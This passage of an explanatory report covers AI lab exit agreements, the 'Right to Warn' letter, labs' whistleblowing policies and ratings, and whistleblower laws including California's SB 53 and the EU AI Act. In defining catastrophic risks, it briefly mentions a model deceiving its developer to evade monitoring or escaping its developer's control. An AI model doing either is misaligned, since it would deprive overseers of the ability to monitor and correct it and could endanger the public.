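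The memo did not address access to share sales. In late May, a former employee asked OpenAI whether it would exclude anyone from tender offers under any circumstances, and he was still waiting for an answer when CNBC reported on the issue on 11 June. A spokesperson told CNBC that all eligible current and former employees had been able to sell at the same price, "regardless of where they work or what they signed at departure." OpenAI had given Vox a similar assurance in May, but without mentioning what people had signed. Neither statement covered how much people could sell, or when. In at least two rounds, former employees could sell up to $2 million of equity while current employees could sell up to $10 million, and former employees usually had to wait months longer to sell.

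OpenAI kept former employees who had joined competitors out of its official tender offers and arranged separate sales for them. It cited security, because the law required it to share certain information with every seller in an offer, and in the past this had included detailed financial data and unannounced terms of its deals with Microsoft. A company has a fair interest in keeping such material from a rival's staff, but that reason does not apply to a critic who works for a university or a charity.

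Later in June the company changed most of these rules. According to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024), it gave current and former staff the same sales limit, let people who worked for competitors take part in the sales, and promised not to enforce any clause that forced former employees to sell their units back at fair market value. Current employees would still come first if holders wanted to sell more than investors had agreed to buy. OpenAI did not clarify whether former employees could join its donation rounds, in which staff could give equity to charity and get a tax benefit. Fortune (2024) reported that by December the company was applying the looser rules to a new tender offer.

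The equity was still not easy to sell under the fairer rules. In July 2026, a former OpenAI researcher named Ho told Fortune (2026) that he was "stressing about what's going to happen" to vested equity that made up a huge part of his wealth. Anyone in his position has a strong interest in the company's valuation and in staying on good terms with it, though Ho was not complaining about a gag clause.

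### Anthropic and other labs

The dispute led people to ask what other labs required. Soon afterwards, someone publicly alleged, citing private information, that Anthropic had given at least one employee a significant financial incentive to promise never to criticise the company and to keep that promise secret. They did not claim that Anthropic had threatened anyone's vested equity.

An Anthropic co-founder responded in July 2024 that the company had never tied non-disparagement to vested equity, but had included standard non-disparagement terms by default in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic now thought this routine use conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that the company would not enforce the terms against people who raised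 safety concerns.

The co-founder also said he regretted that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether employees could mention them. A former employee contradicted this, saying that his agreement had explicitly forbidden him to discuss its existence or its terms. The co-founder replied that he did not deny that Anthropic had offered secret non-disparagement agreements, and meant only that everyone could now talk about them. Like OpenAI, Anthropic would continue to honour mutual agreements. It later released the former employee from his whole agreement, not just the part about safety. Another person, who had left in June 2023, said that Anthropic had never offered him such terms, which fits the company's claim that it used them in severance deals rather than for every departure.

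Anthropic's terms therefore shared the most troubling feature of OpenAI's secrecy clause, but employees did not risk losing pay they had already earned. Anthropic's promise not to enforce the terms against safety concerns was also narrower than a full release, because people can disagree about whether a complaint concerns safety. Much less is known about the other labs. One researcher who left OpenAI before his equity vested said that he was under a time-limited non-solicitation clause with Alphabet, Google's parent company, and described it as far more normal. However, one person's contract is weak evidence of how a company treats everyone who leaves.

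### Ordinary severance and pay already earned

Employers have a reasonable case for non-disparagement clauses in ordinary severance deals. Dismissals can turn bitter, and the employee may not know all the reasons for the decision, some of which may involve confidential facts about colleagues. If the employee attacks the company in public, the company may be unable to respond without revealing those facts or creating new grounds for a lawsuit. It therefore offers extra money for a release of claims and a promise not to disparage it. A confidentiality clause keeps the amount private so that the next person to leave does not demand the same. Lawyers include both clauses in standard templates, and their presence does not mean a company is hiding a scandal.

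An employee who dislikes such a deal can refuse it and lose only money that the company did not already owe. OpenAI's agreement gave leavers, in return for their silence, only the right to keep equity they had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". The bar on selling shares is less clearly unusual. Doug Brayley, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that OpenAI seemed to be playing hardball but was far from the only private company to do so, since such companies generally keep wide discretion over the resale of their shares. But using that discretion to obtain a promise of silence has much the same effect on the employee as threatening to cancel the equity.

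Unvested equity is a different case. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before his first equity would have vested, and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. Coxon gave up a large potential reward, but anyone who left that early would have lost it, whether or not they agreed to keep quiet. Kokotajlo, by contrast, had already done the work for which OpenAI granted him equity.

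A company could use a much narrower contract than either lab did to protect itself from an unfair account of a dismissal. It could pay the employee not to discuss the dismissal, while leaving them free to say that they had signed the contract and to criticise the company's later conduct.

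## The call for a right to warn and the companies' answers

OpenAI's promises of May 2024 covered only its own exit paperwork. On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of frontier labs asked the whole industry to go further in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the open letter that William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo signed. According to VentureBeat, 11 of the signatories were current or former OpenAI employees and the other two came from Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names, and the six who stayed anonymous included all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current lab employee to sign by name. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

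The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks from AI "are not yet regulated". Suppose an engineer discovers that her company has halved the time it spends testing a model for dangerous capabilities. If no law requires the tests, a law that protects only reports of crimes does not help her. More than two years later, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, were still urging federal lawmakers to close this gap, although some states had passed their own laws.

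The signatories asked the companies to make four promises voluntarily. They did not describe a specific danger in any system, an omission highlighted by the headline of Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024). But those still bound by confidentiality agreements could hardly have given details, and the signatories were asking for permission to do so.

### Criticism, anonymous reports and open discussion

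Under the first principle, a company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and would not punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". That wording would bar a company from cancelling a critic's equity or excluding them from share sales. The principle would still allow a company to pay someone not to discuss an ordinary workplace dispute. Saunders explains in his commentary that the principle concerns only personal opinions and public information, so it puts no secrets at risk.

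In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders gave an example of what could happen without a right to warn. Under the old exit terms, OpenAI could have fired a dissenting member of its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that advises on whether a model is safe enough to release. It could then have used the threat to their equity to stop them from telling the public or the government about the dispute.

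The second principle calls for a "verifiably anonymous" way to take concerns to the company's board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. "Verifiably" implies that employees should be able to check that the company cannot identify them. Saunders wants all the recipients to get the report at the same time, so that managers cannot suppress it. At his imaginary company, AICorp, a report goes to every director, to an official at a suitable regulator, and to a technical specialist at a government body with no regulatory power. In his example of a bad system, a whistleblower hotline reaches a single director, who can tell who is calling.

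The independent organisation would have to protect the confidential information it received. Saunders hopes it would be credible enough to announce, without giving details, that it had received several concerns and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly on a particular issue. This would warn the public without revealing the company's secrets, though people would have to take the organisation's word for it.

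Under the third principle, a company would support a culture of open criticism by letting its staff discuss risk-related concerns with outsiders, including the public, as long as they protected trade secrets and other intellectual property. This requires more of a company than a hotline does, because it applies to everyday work. Saunders suggests that AICorp could encourage its employees to post monthly about how their safety work is going, including failures, and to share unfinished technical work for feedback. AICorp would break the principle if it quietly reprimanded employees for negative posts. An employee would misuse it if she posted complaints about her manager that had nothing to do with the systems she was building.

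Leopold Aschenbrenner did something similar to what Saunders describes when he sent a brainstorming document to three outside researchers in 2023. Under this principle, OpenAI could have objected to any trade secrets in the document, but not to his sharing internal views about safety.

### The fallback of going public

Under the fourth principle, the most controversial, a company would promise not to retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about a risk after other processes have failed. The signatories accepted that employees should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and that once a company has an adequate anonymous process for reaching the board, regulators and an independent organisation, employees should try it first. Until then, in the signatories' view, employees should remain free to go straight to the public.

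This gives companies an incentive to build a good reporting channel, because a lab can then reasonably insist that its staff use it before talking to a journalist, which it can't do if every complaint goes to its own managers.

It is harder to say when a process has failed. In Saunders's example, AICorp has 30 days to explain how it will deal with a concern. An employee named Eve hears nothing in that time, so she speaks to a reporter, revealing as little confidential information as she can. The case would be less clear if AICorp had replied after 20 days that its experts had examined the problem and disagreed with her. Saunders writes that nobody should need the fallback if the other processes are "fair and responsive", which suggests that such a disagreement alone would not justify going public. He also wants to protect employees who publicly claim that the process has failed, but neither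 he nor the letter says who should decide whether they are right. The independent organisation could help, because Eve would have a much weaker case for going public if it had also found her evidence weak.

Saunders acknowledges that these are principles rather than laws and that companies would have to work out the details. In his commentary, he does specify that employees could include trade secrets in an anonymous report, because the recipients would have a duty to protect them, but not in ordinary public criticism. The fallback covers all confidential information related to a concern, so an employee could make a trade secret public as a last resort.

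In the hypothetical case of the memo about a model whose reasoning is hard to follow, the writer could send the whole memo to the board and the independent experts. She could publish her argument about the danger and the record of what managers knew. She could publish the page explaining the design only if the other channels had failed and nobody could understand the warning without it.

Asking employees to start with internal channels also exposes them to some risk. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a non-profit that supports people who want to raise concerns from inside AI companies. Its *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) cites research by Kohn and colleagues which found that internal whistleblowers account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. But they would make up most cases even if reporting internally were no more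 dangerous than reporting externally, because most people complain internally first. Three-quarters of those who received awards from the US securities regulator's whistleblower programme did so, according to figures in AIWI's *AI Companies*. Still, following the proper procedure does not guarantee safety, which is why anonymity matters so much to the signatories' plan.

### Mistakes, rivals and trust

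An employee who sincerely believes that a model is dangerous may be wrong, for example because she saw a failed test and didn't know that another team had already fixed the problem. The signatories would send her concern to people who have the expertise to check it and no financial interest in dismissing it. Saunders adds that managers can misjudge risks too, because people who have spent years building something find it hard to think critically about its dangers.

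He gives an example from OpenAI's work on its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for measuring and managing dangerous capabilities. The first draft left open whether OpenAI would release a system that it knew posed a "Critical" risk, the highest level. Saunders and several colleagues objected, and the company committed not to release systems rated High or Critical unless it could reduce the risk. The employees got a serious gap fixed without telling anyone outside, which supports open debate inside a lab but does not show that an employee who loses such a debate should be able to publish confidential information. AIWI's Third Opinion service is a partial remedy. It lets insiders put questions anonymously to independent experts without revealing confidential information, though the quality of the advice depends on which facts an employee feels able to share.

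Disclosures may also help rival companies and hostile states. The signatories tried to limit this danger by protecting trade secrets in public criticism and by asking employees to reveal no more than necessary. In his essay on the AGI race, Saunders argues that the risk of "information leaking to enemies" should not always decide whether a lab consults outsiders about a risky decision, and that a lab that cites this risk should be able to describe a specific threat based on active intelligence. The lab could also ask outsiders for advice about hypothetical situations before they arise.

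That answer is least convincing for training methods. An engineer may not realise which details would be valuable to a competitor, and she cannot take them back once a newspaper has printed them. The signatories' plan depends on her judgement when she is likely to be angry with the company and to lack advice.

The third difficulty is trust between colleagues. Researchers need to admit mistakes and test half-formed ideas on each other, and they may stop doing so, or stop writing anything down, if they think a colleague might quote them in public. When OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026, a spokesperson accused them of "breaking the trust essential to our work", as Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* reported.

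Saunders replies that secrecy can also destroy trust. He had planned to leave OpenAI mostly quietly, to avoid causing problems for the people who stayed, but the exit agreement "broke my trust completely". He also thinks companies are healthier when staff can discuss small concerns openly, before a cover-up turns them into a bigger story. His reply is mainly about whether employees can trust their managers, and is less reassuring to a researcher who fears that a colleague will repeat a careless remark. Saunders thinks employees should be free to disclose, for example, that staff openly say they do not care whether their AI is fair, which would probably make that researcher more nervous. A company could reduce the problem by protecting disclosures about test results and decisions, while treating a colleague's passing comments as private unless they help explain a decision.

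### OpenAI's policy on raising concerns

On the day the letter appeared, OpenAI agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and said it already had an anonymous hotline and a Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). OpenAI had introduced the hotline, called the Integrity Line, in April 2024, the month news broke of the two researchers' dismissals. The committee was about a week old and was not the independent body the signatories wanted. Its members were Sam Altman, three other directors and five engineering executives, according to SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024).

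In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier lab to publish its whistleblowing policy. The three-page *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) directed employees to their managers, HR, the legal department or the Integrity Line. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* found that the policy offered few specific protections and questioned how much of it was public relations. AIWI worried most about the role of the legal department, whose first duty is to protect the company.

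The January 2026 version of the policy is 13 pages long and gives the central role to OpenAI's Compliance team, which manages the Integrity Line. It also creates a separate category for AI safety concerns. Compliance reviews these with experts and can pass them to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. AIWI had made 13 recommendations and judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed 8 of them. OpenAI had told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when it received the recommendations.

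OpenAI gives employees weaker guarantees when they report safety concerns than when they report misconduct. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally promises an update within 30 days. For a report about AI safety, it promises only to tell the employee when the review has ended, so the employee has no deadline after which they could say that the process had failed. OpenAI says the review is not a formal investigation, and Compliance may conclude that the right people are already making the decision. AIWI also found no right of appeal and no clear evidence that Compliance is independent of OpenAI's executives.

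The company says it cannot access metadata that would identify anyone who reports anonymously through the Integrity Line, and that it can exchange messages with them without learning who they are. This is a real attempt at anonymity, but employees cannot easily test these claims, so it falls short of the letter's "verifiable" standard. On a small team, the content of a report may also identify its author.

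OpenAI protects reports to public authorities but not to independent experts. For staff in the European Union, an appendix explains that the law may protect disclosure to the media or civil society groups in limited circumstances. These include when the company or an authority failed to take appropriate action in time, when the public interest is in imminent or manifest danger, and when going to an authority would risk retaliation or the loss of evidence. These conditions resemble the signatories' fallback, but OpenAI lists them as legal requirements and makes no similar promise to its staff in San Francisco.

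Even a clear ban on retaliation is difficult to enforce. In January 2026, the month of the new policy, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders would find it almost impossible to tell whether the company broke its own rule.

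### Anthropic's channel for breaches of its safety policy

Anthropic was slower to publish its whistleblowing policy. In November 2025, it was still telling researchers that the policy was not public, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025). Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* described three internal channels: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, a forum for general safety suggestions, and an anonymous channel for possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models.

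By late January 2026, Anthropic had published the rules for the anonymous channel. Reports go through NAVEX, an outside reporting service, to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy. AIWI noted that research partners and organisations that evaluate Anthropic's models also seem able to report breaches through the channel. The rules do not cover other misconduct or violations of the law, which Anthropic deals with in policies it has not released.

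Another weakness of the focus on breaches is that Anthropic can change the rules. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy weakened the company's commitment to pause development. An employee who thought this change was more dangerous than any breach of the old version would have to raise it somewhere else, because it would not count as a breach.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google has not published a whistleblowing policy for DeepMind, so outsiders cannot see how the company would handle a report about a dangerous model. Google's general code of conduct lists where employees and contractors can raise concerns and forbids retaliation. The company says staff can also take concerns to senior leaders through dedicated internal channels.

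In October 2026, it emerged that some of DeepMind's British contracts went against the letter's first principle. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had resigned over Google's military work, posted a clause from a confidentiality agreement he signed in 2024. He said it forbade any criticism forever and made no exception for legally protected disclosures, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. Kirsch had formally complained about it in September without result. On the day he posted the clause, Sofia Liguori, another engineer who had resigned, told the BBC she was not supposed to criticise Google for the rest of her life. Colleagues then checked their contracts, and some found the same wording.

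On 30 October, a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against former employees. A spokesperson later said that Google had removed the restriction on former employees from contracts for new hires. Existing contracts did not change, and NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reports that current staff want the clause removed from those too. Like the former OpenAI employees in 2024, they have an assurance about what the company intends to do, but the contracts they signed do not reflect it.

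Meta has a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy, but it is not public. In answers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on their safety practices, Meta said it was also developing a procedure for reporting catastrophic risks and breaches of its safety framework. Employees would be able to report anonymously, and all reports would eventually reach an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. A concern about a rushed release could therefore reach the executive in charge of the company's AI work. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

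xAI has disclosed the least of the five companies. It said in the Future of Life Institute's *Survey Responses* (2025) that it had a non-public policy which applied only to its own employees. The company has also said that staff can take concerns about "imminent threats to public safety" to government agencies. That might not cover a slow decline in the quality of its testing, and xAI has not publicly described an anonymous channel.

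### Independent ratings

The Future of Life Institute scored each company's whistleblowing policy on 29 items, using public documents and the companies' survey answers up to 3 June 2026. It gave zero where it had no information. The table shows the overall scores and the scores for the items closest to the letter's demands, all out of 10.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
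| Overall quality | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Anonymous two-way reporting | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear right to report to outside authorities | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Protection for reports to AI safety bodies and regulators | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Protection for responsible disclosure to the media | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Exceptions to secrecy and non-disparagement agreements | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

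Some of these scores are hard to accept. OpenAI got zero for anonymous two-way reporting, although its policy describes such a system. Google got 9 for exceptions to secrecy and non-disparagement agreements a few months before its British staff found the lifetime clause. Much of the evidence about Google came from its own answers, which may have been accurate about its general policy but left out some contracts. The small gap between the top three companies therefore means little.

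OpenAI's zero for reports to AI safety bodies looks more significant because, three months after the index appeared, the company fired the three researchers, whom it accused of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argued that the firings exposed the risks of leaving labs to regulate themselves. He helps lead AIWI, which campaigns for stronger whistleblower protection.

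AIWI runs a separate campaign, with more than 35 signatories, that asks AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. It rates companies only on how much they disclose, regardless of the quality of their policies. It places only OpenAI at Level 1, for having a public policy. Anthropic is at Level 0, which means it has disclosed that it has a policy but outsiders cannot evaluate it. The Future of Life Institute is less strict and counts Anthropic's policy as public. AIWI points out that these policies contain no trade secrets, so labs can hardly cite competition or national security as a reason for withholding them.

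No lab has reached Level 2, which requires evidence of how the system works in practice, such as the number of reports, what happened to them and how many people complained of retaliation. By comparison, 54% of the 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study cited by AIWI published statistics on their whistleblowing cases. Outsiders do not know whether anyone has ever used the AI labs' channels to stop or delay a dangerous release.

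## What the law protects, from the 2024 SEC complaint to 2026

A lab can change its reporting policy at any time, so an employee with a concern also needs to know how the law protects her. In the United States, her protection depends on what she reports, whom she tells and sometimes what her job is. Older laws mostly protect people who report crimes or breaches of regulations. Some newer laws also protect people who report a serious danger, but American law still gives very little protection to someone who takes a concern to an independent expert or a journalist.

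### The complaint to the SEC

By the start of July 2024, a few weeks after OpenAI withdrew its exit terms, one or more anonymous whistleblowers had asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate the company's agreements. The SEC regulates the sale of shares and other investments. They filed a formal complaint, and a letter on their behalf to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, followed on 1 July. The Washington Post obtained both documents from a congressional source, according to Whistleblower Network News. The whistleblowers' law firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, said in a statement of 13 July, *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), that the contracts blocked employees from raising legitimate concerns about AI safety with federal regulators.

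The complaint relied on Rule 21F-17(a), which the SEC adopted in 2011. The rule forbids impeding a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law. A company can break it by enforcing, or just threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement against such a person. The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones, and OpenAI had sold stakes to investors and granted equity to its staff.

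The whistleblowers objected that the agreements' non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, that employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and that employees had to give up any whistleblower award. In cases worth more than $1 million, the SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, so the waiver removed a large incentive to report. In the Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, Senator Grassley said OpenAI's practices appeared to discourage people from speaking up and from receiving "due compensation" for it.

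The SEC does not have to show that a contract silenced anyone. In its first case under the rule, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 over a confidentiality statement used in internal investigations, although the SEC knew of no employee whom the statement had silenced. The 2023 case against Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, is closer to OpenAI's. Monolith paid $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing employees waive their whistleblower awards. If OpenAI's agreements contained the terms the whistleblowers described, the complaint was strong. But penalties of this size would matter little to a company worth many billions of dollars.

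OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong replied that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process, according to WhatJobs' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File SEC Complaint Over Safety Risks*. The policy could reassure only employees who knew about it and understood that it overrode their signed contract. Removing the terms also did not settle whether the earlier contracts had broken the rule. The letter to Gensler asked the commissioners to investigate those contracts and review the company's corrections.

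No outcome of the complaint is publicly known. The SEC does not normally confirm investigations, and it can close a case without announcing it. Even a successful complaint would have given only limited protection to employees with safety concerns, because the rule covers only communication with the SEC about securities law. It would protect an employee who reported that OpenAI had told investors it tested its models thoroughly while knowing that it did not, but not one who simply thought a model was dangerous.

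### Protection for reporting a violation

Employers in California can normally dismiss people without giving a reason. An employee fired for speaking up therefore needs a law that makes that reason illegal, and she may need another to protect her from a lawsuit over what she disclosed.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act, the federal law that xAI used against its former engineer, also protects people from some lawsuits. They are not liable under federal or state trade secret law if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The same immunity covers trade secrets disclosed in court filings made under seal. Employers must give notice of this immunity in their confidentiality agreements, and those that don't cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from an employee they sue. Whistleblower Network News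 reported that Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto listed the Act among the laws that OpenAI's agreements potentially violated.

The immunity does not stop a company from firing the person who made the report, and it applies only if she suspects that someone broke the law. The law firm also cited a provision of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act that makes it a crime to retaliate against someone for giving law enforcement truthful information about a federal offence. That provision does cover dismissal, but only if the report concerns such an offence.

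Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code is the state's main protection against dismissal for whistleblowing. It prohibits employers from punishing employees who report something they have reasonable cause to believe violates a law or regulation, whether they report it to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. Employers also may not adopt policies that prevent such reports. The section covers all employees, whatever their duties, and does not require them to prove that a violation took place.

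If an employee sues, she must first show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. The employer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. Putting this burden on the employer helps her a great deal, because the company holds most of the evidence about its own motives. But section 1102.5 does not apply when an employer acts against someone for violating the confidentiality of trade secrets. If she attaches a page of technical design to her report, the company may say it fired her for disclosing that page.

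The National Labor Relations Act gives most private-sector employees the right to act together over their pay and working conditions, with or without a union, including by talking to journalists. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, ruled that an employer broke the law merely by offering workers severance agreements with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses. But the board's position on such questions tends to change with its membership. The Act also excludes supervisors, so a researcher who manages a team may have no rights under it.

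The Act's main weakness for safety researchers is that a danger to the public is not a working condition. In 2004, the board ruled that the Act did not protect two nurses who had called a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home, because they had called for the sake of the residents. AI researchers could probably rely on the Act if they jointly complained that exhausting deadlines were making their jobs intolerable, but they would have a much weaker claim if they complained that the same deadlines had produced an unsafe model.

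None of these laws clearly helps the engineer in the earlier example whose company halves its safety testing, because she may have no violation to report.

### What SB 53 added in California

California partly closed this gap with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. The governor approved it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). The whistleblower provisions responded to concerns from employees at companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025).

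The Act applies to frontier developers, which it defines as companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. They may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for a protected report, or make, adopt or enforce a policy or contract that prevents such a report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that a covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include a catastrophe caused by a model, a loss of control that injures someone, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring.

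This definition leaves out many people who might notice a problem. A researcher who tests models for dangerous behaviour is almost certainly covered, while an engineer who makes training faster may not be, even if she is the first to see the same behaviour. Outside contractors are not covered because they are not employees. In borderline cases, a company could also dispute whether an employee was covered after the employee has taken the risk of speaking.

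A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the Act. A catastrophic risk, in short, is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The model must do so in one of a few listed ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

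An employee does not have to wait for a disaster or show that the developer broke a law. But the threshold excludes many harms. If a chatbot encouraged vulnerable people to hurt themselves, the injuries would come from many separate conversations, so an employee who warned about them would probably have to rely on other laws.

The Act protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a person with authority over the employee, and another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Journalists, independent assessors, state legislators and local officials are not on the list. Cities have little room to add protections of their own because the Act overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically concern how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

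Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run a reasonable internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the person who reported every month and share summaries of the reports and its responses with its officers and directors every quarter (Greenberg Traurig, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, 2025). It does not share this information with any officer or director whom the report accuses. All frontier developers must tell staff about their rights.

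For covered employees, these duties go further than OpenAI's own policy, which promises people who report an AI safety concern only that they will hear when the review has ended. They also meet part of the second demand in the "right to warn" letter, since reports now have to reach the board and employees can go to a public authority, but they do not include the independent expert organisation the letter asked for. Luskin (2025), who criticised the law in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, still counted the secure channel and the posting of employees' rights as a step forward.

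According to CalMatters' summary of the bill, employees can use the anonymous process if they believe in good faith that there is a danger or violation. The ban on retaliation requires "reasonable cause", which is a stricter test because a sincere belief may rest on thin evidence. An employee with a sincere but poorly supported worry may therefore be entitled to use the channel but not be protected from retaliation if the company identifies her.

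If a covered employee sues over retaliation, the employer faces the same heavy burden of proof as under section 1102.5, and the court can award the employee legal fees if she wins. From 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised figures each year on the reports that covered employees make. These should give outsiders some idea of whether people use the law, but they will not show how many concerns stay inside the labs' own channels.

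SB 53 also turns some of the companies' promises into legal duties, which helps employees who are not covered. A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. If the engineer's company had promised in its framework to run the tests for two months and stopped after one, it would have violated the Act, and she could report the violation under section 1102.5 whatever her job was.

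If the company had never promised a particular length of testing, she would have no violation to report and would have to meet the legal test for catastrophic risk. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. An employee who thinks the change itself is dangerous would likewise have no violation to report and would have to meet the same test.

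### Laws elsewhere that cover danger

Some states already protected reports of danger in general, without an AI-specific law. Since 2022, section 740 of New York's Labor Law has protected employees who tell a supervisor or a public body about an activity they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if it breaks no law. It covers former employees and individual contractors, whatever their duties, and doesn't require a risk of 50 casualties. Before going to a public body, a whistleblower must usually make a good-faith effort to notify the employer. Section 740 is likely to matter more to whistleblowers than the RAISE Act, New York's law for frontier developers, which deals mainly with safety plans and incident reports.

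Illinois has had a similar rule since January 2025, when an amendment to its Whistleblower Act took effect. The Act now protects employees who report what they believe in good faith to be a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. An engineer in a lab's New York or Chicago office may therefore have better protection than a colleague who sends the same warning from San Francisco, where most of the leading American labs are based.

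Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, goes further. The Employment Rights Act 1996 allows a worker to report information that she reasonably believes is in the public interest and tends to show a danger to someone's health or safety. A contract term is void to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. So Google could not have used its lifetime ban on criticism to stop such a disclosure, although an employee reading a clause with no exceptions might not know this.

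British law can also protect disclosures to a journalist or an independent expert, under stricter conditions. The worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must behave reasonably in the circumstances. The worker must also normally have raised the matter before, or have good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. These conditions resemble the fallback in the "right to warn" letter, with the advantage that a tribunal decides whether the worker met them.

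The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. From 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive covers employees, former employees, self-employed contractors, and people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers. An evaluator whose employer tests a lab's models under contract could therefore be protected.

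A person who reports must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach. The directive counts acts that defeat the purpose of the rules as breaches, along with acts that are plainly unlawful. The AI Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as a loss of control. A decision to release a model that nobody could monitor might break that duty, so an employee in Paris could more easily describe the danger as a breach than her colleague in California could.

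Under the directive, employees may go to the press only as a last resort, subject to the conditions that OpenAI lists in its policy for European staff. An employee whose disclosure qualifies is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement or revealing a trade secret, provided she reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to expose the breach. But an American employee who lost her job in San Francisco would probably struggle to rely on European law, even if her employer sold the same model in Europe.

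### The federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give employees across the United States a right closer to New York's. A bipartisan group of senators introduced it on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, according to U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). The House of Representatives has a matching bill.

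The bill would protect three kinds of report:

- a violation of federal law connected with the development or use of AI
- a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security
- a security weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI technology

The second would help the engineer whose company halved its testing, if she could identify a danger the company was neglecting. The last would cover reports like Saunders's about OpenAI's access controls, and perhaps memos like the one Aschenbrenner sent the board.

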